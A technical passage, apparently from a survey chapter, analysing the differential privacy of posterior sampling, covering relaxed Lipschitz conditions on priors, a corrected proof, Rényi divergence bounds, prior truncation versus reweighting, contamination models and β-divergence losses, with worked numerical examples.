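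This comparison favours posterior sampling. The researchers scaled the noise on the counts to all 17 variables, so it protected a whole record. For posterior sampling they set p_min = e^(−ε/2), which accounts for only one of the 17 factors. Below ε = 1.39, this formula requires a minimum probability above one half, which is impossible for a yes-or-no variable. To protect a whole record at ε = 1, every conditional probability would have to lie between 0.493 and 0.507, and a classifier with such limits could barely tell the two classes apart.

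Their second experiment used linear regression with normal errors to predict annual income from 14 demographic features in 370,000 US census records, training on a tenth of the records. The coefficients had a normal prior, cut off at a maximum vector length to limit how much the log-likelihood could change. The private predictions were only slightly worse than those of ordinary regression, and a more concentrated prior made both worse.

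The privacy this gave depends on the cut-off, which was 10/√b for a prior with precision (inverse variance) b. If each record's features have length at most 1, income is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the errors have variance 1, then limiting the coefficient vector to length r gives ε ≤ (1 + r)². At b = 100 the cut-off is 1 and ε is at most 4. At b = 1 the cut-off is 10 and the bound is 121, so a model that predicted well at that setting would have almost no guaranteed privacy.

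## Choosing a prior that favours insensitive parameters

The uniform condition rules out any prior that includes parameters with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants, such as a prior over all coin rates from 0 to 1. The relaxed condition of Dimitrakakis and colleagues permits such parameters as long as the prior gives them little probability.

### The relaxed condition

As before, L(θ) is the Lipschitz constant of the log-likelihood at θ. The relaxed condition requires two positive constants, c and L₀, for which the prior probability of sensitive parameters falls at least exponentially:

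ξ( L(θ) > L ) ≤ e^(−c(L − L₀)) for every L ≥ L₀.

The prior is unrestricted over parameters whose constant is at most L₀. Above L₀, c sets how fast the remaining probability must shrink as the constant grows. With L₀ = 1 and c = 2, at most 13.5% of the prior probability can lie on parameters with a constant above 2, and at most 1.8% on those with a constant above 3.

A uniform prior on the coin's rate gives probability 2/(1 + e^L) to constants above L. This is less than 2e^(−L), so the condition holds with c = 1 and L₀ = ln 2, and no larger c works. A prior that favours rates near 1/2 allows a larger c. The Beta(α, α) prior, with density proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(α−1), acts like a uniform prior updated on α − 1 yes answers and α − 1 no answers. With α = 2, the probability of constants above L is at most 6e^(−2L), so the condition holds with c = 2 and L₀ = 0.9. In general, c can be as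 large as α.

As with the uniform condition, checking a single record is enough if the records are independent given θ.

### What it guarantees

The guarantee also involves a third constant, which compares the best-fitting parameter with the prior's average:

C = max over all datasets x and parameters θ of p_θ(x) / φ(x).

C is at least 1, because φ(x) averages the likelihood over the prior and a maximum is never below an average. If the prior covers finitely many parameters, C is at most 1/p, where p is the smallest prior probability of any parameter that fits some dataset best. Moving prior probability away from sensitive parameters raises c, but may also raise C, because those parameters fit some datasets best.

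With c > 1, the result of Dimitrakakis and colleagues is

KL( ξ(· | x) ‖ ξ(· | y) ) ≤ C · (1 + 2L₀ + 1/c) · ρ(x, y).

Pinsker's inequality then gives for every set B of parameters

|ξ(B | x) − ξ(B | y)| ≤ √( (C/2) · (1 + 2L₀ + 1/c) · ρ(x, y) ).

This limits the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio, so it is a privacy guarantee with ε = 0 and a positive δ.

### The proof, with one step repaired

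The log ratio of the two posteriors at θ is the sum of ln(p_θ(x)/p_θ(y)) and ln(φ(y)/φ(x)), as under the uniform condition. The KL divergence is the average of this sum over the posterior for x.

For the likelihood part, the posterior for x equals the prior reweighted by p_θ(x)/φ(x), which never exceeds C. The posterior average of L(θ)·ρ is therefore at most C times its prior average. The average of a non-negative quantity is the area under its tail probabilities, so

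average of L(θ) under the prior ≤ L₀ + ∫ from L₀ to ∞ of e^(−c(t − L₀)) dt = L₀ + 1/c.

The likelihood part is thus at most C·(L₀ + 1/c)·ρ.

For the normalising constants, the Lipschitz condition at each θ gives

φ(y)/φ(x) ≤ ∫ (p_θ(x)/φ(x)) · e^(L(θ)ρ) dξ(θ).

The same tail calculation shows that the prior average of e^(L(θ)ρ) is at most e^(L₀ρ) · c/(c − ρ), and this is at most e^((1+L₀)ρ) when ρ ≤ c − 1. The average is guaranteed to be finite only if c > ρ, which is why the theorem requires c > 1.

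At this point the published proof bounds p_θ(x)/φ(x) by C and concludes that φ(y)/φ(x) ≤ C·e^((1+L₀)ρ). It then gives the log of this bound as C(1 + L₀)ρ, but the log is ln C + (1 + L₀)ρ. With C = 2, L₀ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the correct value is 0.84, while the published expression gives 0.3. The error appears in both the 2016 preprint and the journal version.

The theorem survives, because a more careful bound gives the published expression. The weights p_θ(x)/φ(x) average to exactly 1 under the prior, so we can subtract 1 from the exponential before bringing in C:

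φ(y)/φ(x) ≤ 1 + ∫ (p_θ(x)/φ(x)) · (e^(L(θ)ρ) − 1) dξ(θ) ≤ 1 + C · (e^((1+L₀)ρ) − 1).

Let u = e^((1+L₀)ρ), which is at least 1. Since C ≥ 1, Bernoulli's inequality gives 1 + C(u − 1) ≤ u^C, so log(1 + C(u − 1)) ≤ C(1 + L₀)ρ. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

This covers datasets at distance at most c − 1. For larger distances, the proof moves from x to y through intermediate datasets and adds up the logs. If ρ counts changed records, no step can be shorter than 1, so the argument needs c ≥ 2. Scaling the distance down, as the journal version does for smaller c, doesn't work because it shrinks c by the same factor. Keeping the term c/(c − ρ) instead of rounding it up is simpler. For one replaced record and any c > 1, the KL divergence is then at most C·(2L₀ + 1/c + ln(c/(c − 1))).

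### How much the bound tells us

When one record is replaced, ρ = 1. Since C is at least 1 and the bracket exceeds 1, the bound on total variation distance always exceeds √0.5 ≈ 0.707. So even with the best possible constants, the theorem can't rule out an adversary who tells neighbouring datasets apart with 85% accuracy.

In the main worked example of Dimitrakakis and colleagues, the data are n yes-or-no answers and the prior is Beta(α, α) with α > 1. They find L₀ = ln n, so the bound is at least √(½(1 + 2 ln n)). This is 1.09 for two answers and grows with n, so the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for every n of 2 or more. Part of the problem is avoidable, because ln n comes from treating the data as a count and keeping the binomial coefficient in the likelihood. The coefficient is the same for every θ and cancels in the posterior. Without it, L₀ doesn't grow with n, but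 C still does. With a Beta(2, 2) prior, C is (n + 2)(n + 3)/6, which is 26 for ten answers and 1,751 for a hundred.

They comment that δ increases with n and that this essentially can't be improved unless the analyst trims the prior. However, δ is only a bound, and the true distance doesn't increase with n. With α = 25, the worst case is a dataset in which all the answers agree and one of them changes. The posterior then moves by 0.10 in total variation distance with ten answers and by 0.08 with ten thousand.

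The relaxed condition also gives a limit on the number of posterior draws an adversary needs to tell two datasets apart. The published formula doesn't match its proof. If we follow the proof, the limit for one replaced record and 95% confidence is always below 4.5 draws, compared with 225 for a coin with rates between 0.4975 and 0.5025.

The bound becomes informative when a record can change by a small amount. Suppose the data are a single waiting time between 1 and 10 minutes, exponentially distributed with rate θ. The prior density of θ is 3e^(−3θ). L(θ) equals θ, which has no upper limit, so the uniform condition fails. The ratio between the posteriors for two different times is unbounded however close the times are, so no finite ε exists. The relaxed condition holds with c = 3 and L₀ as close to 0 as we like, and C is 2.07. The posterior therefore moves by at most 1.18·√ρ, with ρ in minutes.

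| Change in the waiting time | Bound on total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.18 (no information) |
| 6 seconds | 0.37 |
| 0.6 seconds | 0.12 |

The true worst case for a six-second change is about 0.013, roughly 28 times smaller than the bound. This ratio grows for smaller changes, because the bound shrinks with the square root of ρ while the true distance shrinks with ρ. Dimitrakakis and colleagues call C "rather loose" and suspect that it may be an artefact of their analysis.

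### Trimmed exponential priors

Most of the other examples use a trimmed exponential prior, with density proportional to e^(−λθ) between two cut-offs θ_min and θ_max and zero elsewhere. In these examples, θ is the rate of an exponential distribution, the inverse scale of a Laplace distribution or the inverse variance of a normal distribution. For the exponential distribution, c = λ and L₀ = θ_min. The upper cut-off is necessary if waiting times can be arbitrarily close to zero, because the density at zero is θ, so without a limit on θ the constant C would be infinite.

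A prior with an upper cut-off satisfies the uniform condition with L = θ_max, which gives a KL divergence of at most 2θ_max·ρ and a proper ε. The relaxed theorem can't improve on this KL bound. At a time of zero, the best-fitting rate is θ_max and the prior's average rate is at most θ_min + 1/λ, so C is at least θ_max/(θ_min + 1/λ). Substituting this into the relaxed bound gives at least 2θ_max·ρ whenever λ ≥ 1, and the theorem requires λ > 1.

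For example, let times run from 0 to 1 hour, with rates between 0.1 and 1 per hour and λ = 2. The uniform condition limits the KL divergence to 2ρ. The relaxed condition limits it to 4.0ρ with the exact value of C, and to 18.8ρ with the paper's formula for C. In this example the protection comes from cutting off the high rates, and the exponential shape of the prior adds nothing to the guarantee.

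### Reweighting against truncation

An analyst can make a prior favour insensitive parameters in two ways. Reweighting keeps every parameter but gives sensitive ones less probability, while truncation removes them. We can compare the two methods exactly in a small family that Dimitrakakis and colleagues use, a coin whose probability of heads is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The Lipschitz constant is ln 4 = 1.39 for 0.2 and 0.8, and ln 1.5 = 0.41 for 0.4 and 0.6.

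Suppose the dataset is a single answer that changes from no to yes. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probabilities of the four rates (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) change from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The total variation distance is 0.4, and the probability of the rate 0.8 rises fourfold. Dimitrakakis and colleagues instead use a prior proportional to e^(−L(θ)), which here gives probability 0.136 to each of the rates 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.364 to each of the rates 0.4 and 0.6.

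| Prior | Total variation distance, one answer | Largest ratio, one answer | Largest ratio, ten yes answers and one changed | Relaxed bound on the distance, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on all four rates | 0.40 | 4 | 14.6 | 1.69 |
| Reweighted by e^(−L(θ)) | 0.31 | 4 | 13.0 | 1.54 |
| Truncated to 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.04 |

Reweighting makes the posterior move less on average, but it barely changes the worst case. A draw of 0.8 is still four times as probable under one dataset as under the other, because the prior probability of 0.8 cancels from that ratio. Reweighting can only change the ratio through the normalising constants, which are equal here. With ten answers, the worst ratio grows towards its limit of e^(2 × 1.39) = 16, with or without reweighting. Truncation lowers that limit to 2.25 for any amount of data.

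More data also reduces the average-case advantage of reweighting. If one of ten answers changes from no to yes, raising the number of yes answers from five to six, the posterior moves by 0.24 under the uniform prior, 0.21 under the reweighted one and 0.19 under the truncated one.

Reweighting matters more in a finer grid, where the most sensitive rates are more extreme. With rates 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, a uniform prior gives the two end rates a combined 10.5% of the probability, and reweighting lowers this to 1.4%. The uniform Lipschitz constant is ln 19 under both priors, so the guaranteed ε remains 5.9.

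### A guarantee that holds "with high probability"

Dimitrakakis and colleagues draw a further corollary from the relaxed condition. It says that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c(L − L₀)), the posterior satisfies

ξ(B | x) ≤ e^(2Lρ) · ξ(B | y) for all datasets x and y and every set B.

They present this as a form of random differential privacy, which Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman defined so that the guarantee may fail for a small share of datasets drawn from the population. They acknowledge that the corollary is conceptually different because its probability is over the prior instead of over datasets.

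The corollary can't be right if read literally. Once the analyst has fixed the prior and the model, the inequality either holds for all datasets or fails for some, so nothing random remains for the probability to describe. A positive probability would then mean that the inequality always holds. The four-rate family with a uniform prior is a counterexample. It satisfies the relaxed condition with c = 2 and L₀ = 1.04. For L = 1.3, the corollary bounds the ratio by e^2.6 ≈ 13.5 with probability at least 0.4, but the ratio in the table is 14.6.

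A weaker statement is true if θ is drawn from the prior and the data are generated from θ. When the analyst then releases one draw from the posterior, that draw has the same distribution as the prior. So with probability at least 1 − e^(−c(L − L₀)), the released parameter has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the likelihood contributes at most Lρ to the evidence that an adversary gains. The normalising constants contribute at most a further C(1 + L₀)ρ, by the proof of the theorem. This protects people in typical datasets if the prior describes the world well, but it gives no such assurance to a billionaire in an income survey whose record is nearly impossible under the prior.

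### What an informative prior achieves without truncation

The four-rate example makes reweighting look weak because it judges every prior by its worst ratio. Allowing a small δ changes the picture. Zheng (2015), in *The Differential Privacy of Bayesian Inference*, studied this for a coin with a Beta prior. No such prior gives one posterior draw a finite ε with δ = 0, because rates near 0 always remain possible. With a positive δ, Zheng proved that α needs to be no larger than about

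(1/ε²) · (ln n + ln(1/δ)),

up to a constant factor, and that no prior with a much smaller α will do. The first version of the theory by Dimitrakakis and colleagues required α to be about 2.46/δ². With δ = 0.00001 that is 25 billion imaginary answers, which would swamp any real survey.

The 1/ε² comes from the least favourable data, a long run of no answers. The posterior for the rate is then centred near α/n with a standard deviation of about √α/n. One extra yes moves the centre by 1/n, which is 1/√α standard deviations. This shift is like that of Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/√α, so halving μ takes four times as many imaginary answers.

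The table shows the effect for 10,000 answers. The second column gives the best possible adversary's accuracy on the least favourable dataset, at even odds and with one draw. The third gives the error the prior adds to the centre of the posterior when 20% of the answers are yes.

| α | Highest accuracy of an adversary | Error added by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform prior) | 68.4% | 0.0001 |
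| 4 | 59.8% | 0.0002 |
| 25 | 54.0% | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 52.0% | 0.0059 |

The sampling error in such a survey is 0.004, so α = 25 reduces accuracy only slightly. A direct calculation for the same least favourable data shows that α = 20 gives ε = 1 with δ below 0.00001. Truncating the prior at 0.378 achieves ε = 1 with δ = 0, but it gave an error of 0.18 in the same case. An informative prior is therefore better than a truncated one when a small δ is acceptable and there is plenty of data. With only 100 answers, though, α = 25 moves the estimate from 0.20 to 0.30.

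The loss of accuracy also grows when there are many categories and few records in each. Zheng describes two studies by other researchers that released synthetic data from models with priors chosen for privacy. One, on commuting distances, systematically overestimated the rare categories. The other found error rates as high as 25% on some real datasets, even at ε = 1. In *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling* (2017), Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri later measured privacy in Rényi divergence, which can account for the stabilising effect of a prior. They obtained privacy either by strengthening the prior or by weakening the influence of the data on the posterior.

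### The price of truncation

Suppose a user prefers the prior ξ*, but the analyst truncates it to the parameters with L(θ) ≤ L and releases N draws. The release has ε = 2LN, as before, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that a user with a utility between 0 and 1 loses an amount of the order of

[1 − ξ*(L(θ) ≤ L)] + √(ln(1/β)/N), with probability at least 1 − β.

The first term is the prior probability that truncation removes, and the second is the error from using a finite number of draws.

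Under a uniform prior on the coin's rate, reaching ε = 4 with one draw requires cutting the range to 0.12–0.88, which removes 24% of the prior. Reaching ε = 1 removes 76%. Truncation removes less if the user believes the rate is near one half. With a Beta(20, 20) prior, the cut for ε = 1 removes only 12%.

Both terms use up the same ε. With a total ε of 4, an analyst can remove 24% of the uniform prior and release one draw, or remove 76% and release four draws, which halves the second term. Dimitrakakis and colleagues think that the number of draws, N, is easier to control than the concentration of the prior. That is true for raising ε, but N can't go below 1, so the prior determines how much privacy is possible.

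Their proof has a gap, because it measures how far truncation moves the prior, while the user's loss depends on how far it moves the posterior. On a given dataset, truncation moves the posterior by exactly the posterior probability of the removed parameters, and the resulting loss is at most twice that. Averaged over datasets generated from the preferred prior, this posterior probability equals the prior probability, so the theorem holds on average but can fail badly on a particular dataset. For example, with a Beta(20, 20) prior truncated for ε = 1, the average loss is at most 0.24, apart from the sampling term. But every draw from the truncated posterior is above 0.377. If 20% of 10,000 answers are yes, and utility is 1 for a response within 0.05 of the true rate and 0 otherwise, the user's actual loss is 1.

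Reweighting the prior can change the posterior by only a limited amount, whatever the dataset. If the two priors never differ by more than a factor e^η at any parameter, the two posteriors never differ by more than a factor e^(2η), and the total variation distance between them is at most η. In the four-rate family η is 0.61, and after one answer the actual distance between the uniform and reweighted posteriors is 0.23. Truncation has no finite η because it sets some probabilities to zero.

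### Drawing from a truncated posterior

For many models, nobody can work out L(θ) on paper for every parameter or sample directly from the truncated posterior. Dimitrakakis and colleagues suggest rejection sampling, which means drawing repeatedly from the ordinary posterior and keeping the first draw that falls inside the allowed range. That draw is an exact sample from the truncated posterior. The method only needs a test of whether a given parameter is allowed.

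Rejection sampling slows down when most of the untruncated posterior lies outside the allowed range. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are yes, the prior is uniform and the allowed rates run from 0.3 to 0.7. About 1.4% of draws fall in that range, so the sampler needs about 70 tries on average per accepted draw. With 10,000 answers and the same share of yes, the nearest allowed rate is 25 standard deviations from the posterior mean, and the sampler would in practice never finish.

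The number of tries also depends on the data. If 21 of the 100 answers are yes instead of 20, the average falls from 70 tries to 40. The privacy guarantee covers the accepted draw but not the time taken to find it, so an adversary who can time the computation gets additional evidence. Stopping after a fixed number of tries doesn't solve this, because a failure shows that the data probably lie far outside the allowed range. With a single parameter, the analyst can avoid the problem by computing the cumulative probability at both ends of the range, picking a uniform random number between those two probabilities and converting it back into a rate. This takes about the same time for every dataset.

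## Models in which one record can change the likelihood without limit

Truncating the prior works for a coin because only an extreme rate can make the likelihood sensitive. In a normal model, an extreme record can do it too. Suppose the records are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and someone replaces a record u with v. The log-likelihood then changes by

ln p_θ(u) − ln p_θ(v) = (u − v) · (θ − (u + v)/2).

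This difference grows without limit as θ moves away from the data, or as u moves away from v with θ fixed. Limiting the ranges of both θ and the records would restore the uniform condition, but the resulting guarantee is weak. If all records lie within a range of width 6 and the prior allows means within a range of width 2, one draw has ε = 6 × 2 = 12, however many records there are.

Many regression models have the same problem. In linear regression, the prediction θ·a for a record with features a replaces θ in the formula. Logistic regression has only yes-or-no outcomes, but changing one label changes the log-likelihood by the score θ·a, which can be arbitrarily large because the usual priors don't bound θ.

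### Rényi divergence between neighbouring posteriors

The uniform condition looks at the most sensitive parameter, even if the posterior almost never produces it. Rényi divergence averages over the posterior instead. For two distributions P and Q and an order q > 1 (most papers call it α), it is

D_q(P ‖ Q) = (1/(q − 1)) · ln( average under P of (P(θ)/Q(θ))^(q−1) ).

The Rényi divergence of order q between P and Q approaches the KL divergence as q falls towards 1, and the log of the largest ratio P(θ)/Q(θ) as q grows. When δ = 0, ε limits the log of that largest ratio. At q = 2, the divergence is the log of the average factor by which a draw from P multiplies an adversary's odds that the data were x. For two unit-variance normal distributions whose means differ by μ, the divergence of order q equals qμ²/2.

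Let P and Q be the posteriors for neighbouring datasets x and y, and let r(θ) = ln( p_θ(x)/p_θ(y) ) be the log-likelihood ratio. The ratio P(θ)/Q(θ) is e^(r(θ)) times φ(y)/φ(x), the ratio of the normalising constants. That second factor is itself an average over the posterior for x, because multiplying p_θ(x) by e^(−r(θ)) turns it into p_θ(y). Writing E for the average over the posterior for x, Zhou and Liu obtain

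D_q(P ‖ Q) = ln E[e^(−r)] + (1/(q − 1)) · ln E[e^((q−1)r)].

This is exact for any model with independent records and any prior.

The earlier survey, with possible rates of 0.3 and 0.7, provides a check. Changing one of its six yes answers to a no lowered the posterior probability that the rate is 0.7 from 84.5% to 50%. The value of r is 0.85 at the rate 0.7 and −0.85 at 0.3, so the two averages are 0.724 and 2.038. Their product, 1.48, is the average factor by which one draw raises the adversary's odds.

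If r(θ) always stays within an interval of width Δ, the worst possible posterior puts all its probability on parameters at the two ends of that interval. At order 2 this gives

D₂ ≤ ln( (1 + cosh Δ)/2 ).

For a coin with a rate between 0.1 and 0.9, Δ is 4.39, which is also the ε from the older theory, and the order-2 bound is 3.03. A draw can raise the odds by a factor of 81 at most and by a factor of 20.8 on average. For rates between 0.3 and 0.7, Δ is 1.69 and the order-2 bound is 0.65.

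This gain doesn't help much with a single draw. A limit on D_q converts into an ordinary guarantee with ε = D_q + ln(1/δ)/(q − 1), so with δ = 0.00001 the 3.03 becomes 14.5, much worse than 4.39. The gain helps more with many draws, because Rényi divergences add up across draws and the analyst can choose the best order at the end. For 100 draws with rates between 0.3 and 0.7, this method lowers ε from 169 to about 73, which is still too large to protect anybody.

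The averages can be finite even when r has no limit. Suppose the posterior distribution of r has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s:

E[e^(t(r − m))] ≤ e^(t²s²/2) for every t, where m is the average of r.

If we set t = −1 and t = q − 1 in the exact formula, m cancels and we get D_q ≤ qs²/2. This bound equals the divergence of normal noise with μ = s.

Zhou and Liu then state that the draw satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = s. This is not true in general, because two pairs of distributions can satisfy the same Rényi limits and still differ in how easily an adversary can tell the two distributions in each pair apart. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen, Pandey and Awan, 2026) derives exactly how much larger than s μ can be. With s = 1, μ can be as high as 1.28, so an adversary may be right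 74% of the time instead of 69%. In general, μ never exceeds 2s. For the normal mean and the regression models below, separate proofs show that μ = s does hold.

### How far one record moves a normal mean

Take 100 records with variance 1 and a normal prior for the mean, centred at 0 with variance 1. The posterior is normal with variance 1/101, and its centre is the sum of the records divided by 101. Replacing u with v moves the centre by |u − v|/101 and leaves the spread unchanged. Measured in posterior standard deviations, the posterior moves by

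μ = |u − v| / √101.

So a posterior draw here is the posterior mean plus normal noise, and μ is exactly the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. With n records of variance σ² and a prior of variance τ², the 101 becomes n + σ²/τ², and the shift is measured in units of σ. The prior therefore counts as σ²/τ² extra records. The table compares the original prior with a much tighter one, whose standard deviation is 0.1.

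| Distance between old and new record | μ, prior SD 1 | Best attack accuracy | μ, prior SD 0.1 | Best attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 62% | 0.42 | 58% |
| 20 | 1.99 | 84% | 1.41 | 76% |
| 100 | 9.95 | above 99.99% | 7.07 | 99.98% |

The tighter prior counts as 100 extra records, so it pulls the estimate halfway to zero. If the records average 0.5, the posterior centres on 0.25. This large bias reduces μ only by a factor of √2. To hide a change of 100 as effectively as the original prior hides a change of 6, the prior would have to count as about 27,700 extra records, compared with the 100 real ones.

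Limiting the records helps much more. If the analyst clips them to a range of width 6, chosen without looking at the data, μ is at most 0.60 with 100 records and 0.06 with 10,000. The guarantee improves with more records, whereas the ε of 12 from the uniform condition does not. Clipping also limits the effect of outliers. Without it, replacing one of 100 records with a value 100 away moves the centre of the posterior by 0.99, or ten posterior standard deviations.

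Statistical agencies use the Fay–Herriot model to make estimates for small areas, combining each area's survey estimate with information from the other areas. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (Das and Drechsler, 2026) shows that one posterior draw from this model is also the posterior mean plus normal noise. Normal noise cannot give a finite ε with δ = 0, but the draw has a finite μ if the outcome is bounded, as a yes-or-no answer is.

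They applied this to poverty rates in 2,462 areas of the United States and smoking rates in 52 parts of Washington state. For an area with the median sample size, survey weights and dependence on other areas, their formula gives a μ of about 0.3 for poverty and 1.4 for smoking. The best possible attack would be right about 56% and 76% of the time, respectively. Survey weights explain much of the risk, because a respondent who represents seven times as many people as average moves the estimate seven times as far. Releasing every area's estimate increases the privacy loss, which they measure as μ²/2, by only a few percent compared with releasing the most exposed area's estimate alone.

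These figures treat the model's variances as known, although the agencies estimate them from the same survey responses. Das and Drechsler suggest declaring the variances fixed. The guarantee then covers only pairs of datasets that would produce the same variance estimates. Das and Drechsler leave open whether enough such pairs exist for the guarantee to be meaningful.

### Regression with a normal prior

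In a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, the distribution of the outcome depends on the features through the score θ·a. Let G be the largest slope that any single record's log-likelihood can have in θ. For logistic regression, G is the greatest length a feature vector can have. With independent normal priors on the coefficients, each with mean 0 and variance τ², Zhou and Liu's bound for replacing one record is

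D_q ≤ 2qG²τ², which corresponds to μ = 2Gτ.

The argument is similar to the one for penalised training. Suppose the log of the posterior curves downwards by at least κ in every direction. Replacing one record changes the slope by at most 2G, so the posterior moves by at most about 2G/κ. A posterior that curves by exactly κ has a standard deviation of 1/√κ, so the shift is 2G/√κ standard deviations. The prior alone guarantees a curvature of 1/τ², and any curvature added by the data makes the shift smaller. *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism* (Gopi, Lee and Liu, 2022) proves the general version, that distinguishing the two posteriors is at least as hard as distinguishing two normal distributions 2G/√κ standard deviations apart, so the bound can be read as a value of μ.

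In the earlier spam filter, with 10,000 messages and λ = 0.01, summing the loss over all records instead of averaging it turns the penalty into a normal prior with variance 1/(λn), or a standard deviation of 0.1. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so one posterior draw has μ = 0.2, and the best attack is right at most 54% of the time. The drawback is that the draw makes the scores random, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1.

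The bound doesn't improve with more data, since the added data may carry no information about a particular coefficient. If only one message in the corpus contains some rare word, the posterior for that word's coefficient depends on the prior and that one message, however many others there are. In logistic regression, the curvature from the data also vanishes when scores are very large. If an analyst could guarantee additional curvature of k(n) on every allowed dataset, 1/τ² + k(n) would replace 1/τ² in the bound.

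Unlike a truncated prior, a normal prior doesn't rule out any value of a coefficient. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it makes a coefficient of 2 very improbable, but enough messages can outweigh the prior.

Linear regression is harder to analyze when a record's features can change. If only its outcome changes, r(θ) is linear in θ, and with known noise variance the posterior is normal, so the analysis for the normal mean still applies. Changing the features makes r(θ) quadratic in θ. Zhou and Liu's bound for that case requires the noise variance to exceed 4τ² times the squared length of the longest feature vector, and it contains a term that grows with n². With 10,000 records, τ = 0.1, unit noise variance, and features and outcomes no larger than 1, that term alone is 800, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Zhou and Liu attribute part of the bound's size to loose steps in the proof.

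### Replacing a record and removing one

Removing a record from a generalised linear model changes the slope of the log-likelihood by at most G instead of 2G. This halves the bound to μ = Gτ and reduces the Rényi bound to a quarter of its size. Changing only the label in logistic regression also gives μ = Gτ, because the log-likelihoods of the two versions of the record differ by exactly the score. Geumlek and colleagues had earlier given a Rényi bound four times as large for that case.

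For the normal mean, removing one of 100 records also increases the posterior variance from 1/101 to 1/100, so the posterior changes even if the record lies exactly at its centre. In that case, the order-2 Rényi divergence between the two posteriors is about 0.00005. It is 0.09 when the removed record is 3 away from the centre, and 0.36 when a record is replaced with one 6 away from the original.

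The posterior without the record has slightly heavier tails than the posterior with it, so its Rényi divergence from the narrower posterior is infinite at every order from 101 upwards. Very rare draws can therefore be strong evidence that the record was absent. The divergence in the other direction is finite at every order, so a Rényi guarantee for a posterior draw needs to hold in both directions.

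### Adding contamination on purpose

Clipping needs a range chosen in advance. Hu, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Guarantees in Posterior Sampling under Contamination*, avoid that by using Huber's contamination model as a defence. They replace each record, with probability p, by a random draw from a public distribution g with heavy tails. The analyst then fits a model that allows for the replacements, in which a record u has likelihood

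(1 − p) · p_θ(u) + p · g(u).

For a record far from anything θ predicts, the first term almost vanishes. The remaining term, p·g(u), is the same for all such θ, so it cancels, and the record has almost no effect on the posterior.

Under the ordinary normal likelihood with variance 1, a record pulls on θ in proportion to its distance from θ. If instead p = 0.3 and g is Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom (a bell curve with heavier tails) centred on the true mean, the pull peaks at a distance of about 2.4 and then falls toward zero. With 100 records from this model, replacing one record moves the posterior by at most about 0.4 posterior standard deviations. However, each contaminated record carries about 46% as much information about the mean as a clean one.

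This protection depends on the other records. A single record at 100 makes the parameter θ = 100 about twenty billion times more probable relative to θ = 0 than it was before. Normally the other 99 records provide much stronger evidence against θ = 100. On an unusual enough dataset they might not, and then one record could still change the posterior substantially.

Hu and colleagues prove a version of the random differential privacy of Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman. If the data come from the contaminated model, a posterior draw satisfies an (ε, δ) guarantee except on datasets whose total probability shrinks exponentially as n grows. The guarantee does not cover these unlikely datasets.

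The theorem has several conditions:

- The family of densities must not be too complex, and clearly different parameters must give clearly different distributions.
- The prior must put enough probability near the true parameter and very little far away.
- The tails of g must be at least as heavy as those of the slope of p_θ(u) in θ. In regression this also requires a limit on the features.

The bound on ε is proportional to the width of the region where the posterior concentrates, divided by p. The analyst can therefore let p shrink as data accumulate, provided it shrinks more slowly than that width, and in the limit the contamination causes no loss of information. In the examples from Hu and colleagues, the guaranteed rates for ε and p are both slightly slower than n^(−1/8), so halving ε takes more than 256 times as much data. The constants are also so unfavourable that the theorem would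 need unrealistically large datasets, and Hu and colleagues recommend reading it as a statement about the limit.

They therefore also estimated ε by simulation. The records came from a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 8, restricted to a range of width 600, and δ was 1/(10n). The reported ε is the 99th percentile over 1,000 simulated datasets.

| Records | Share replaced, n^(−1/8) | Estimated ε |
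|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 2.85 |
| 1,000 | 42% | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.32 |
| 50,000 | 26% | 0.18 |

Here ε falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, much faster than the theorem guarantees. With 1,000 or more records, the contaminated posterior estimated the mean about as well as a private clipped mean, though CoinPress, a specialised method, did better when well tuned. The comparison favours the contaminated posterior because the conversion between privacy measures set a stricter privacy standard for the other two methods, and because their guarantees cover every dataset, while its guarantee covers 99% of simulated ones.

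Another weakness is that the simulations centred g on the true mean, which a real analyst doesn't know. Hu and colleagues say an estimate can be used instead, but g has to be public, and an estimate from the same data reveals something about those data.

Contamination with coin-flip outcomes lowered the estimated ε about fourfold in logistic regression, but contamination raised ε in regression with Cauchy errors, which have very heavy tails. A Cauchy likelihood already gives distant records little influence, so the replacements mostly widened the posterior, making it harder to keep within a small region. Models with ten coefficients needed more data than models with five to reach the same ε.

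### A loss that ignores improbable records

A different remedy leaves the data alone and changes how the posterior scores them. Jewson, Ghalebikesabi and Holmes (2023), in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling*, replace the log-likelihood of each record u with the negative of the loss

ℓ_b(u, θ) = −(1/b) · p_θ(u)^b + (1/(1 + b)) · ∫ p_θ(z)^(1+b) dz, with b > 0.

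Their β is 1 + b. As b approaches 0, this loss becomes the ordinary negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The two losses treat improbable records differently because, as p_θ(u) approaches 0, its logarithm falls without limit, while p_θ(u)^b falls only to 0.

Suppose the density never exceeds M. The first term of the loss then lies between −M^b/b and 0. In a normal model the second term depends only on the variance, so it doesn't change when someone replaces a record. The loss therefore changes by at most M^b/b. The normalising constant can change by the same factor, as in the argument for the uniform condition, and one draw is private with

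ε = 2M^b / b and δ = 0.

The records and the coefficients can be unbounded. For a yes-or-no classifier, including a neural network, M is 1, so ε = 2/b. For normal errors, the analyst needs a lower limit s on their standard deviation, which gives M = 1/(s√(2π)).

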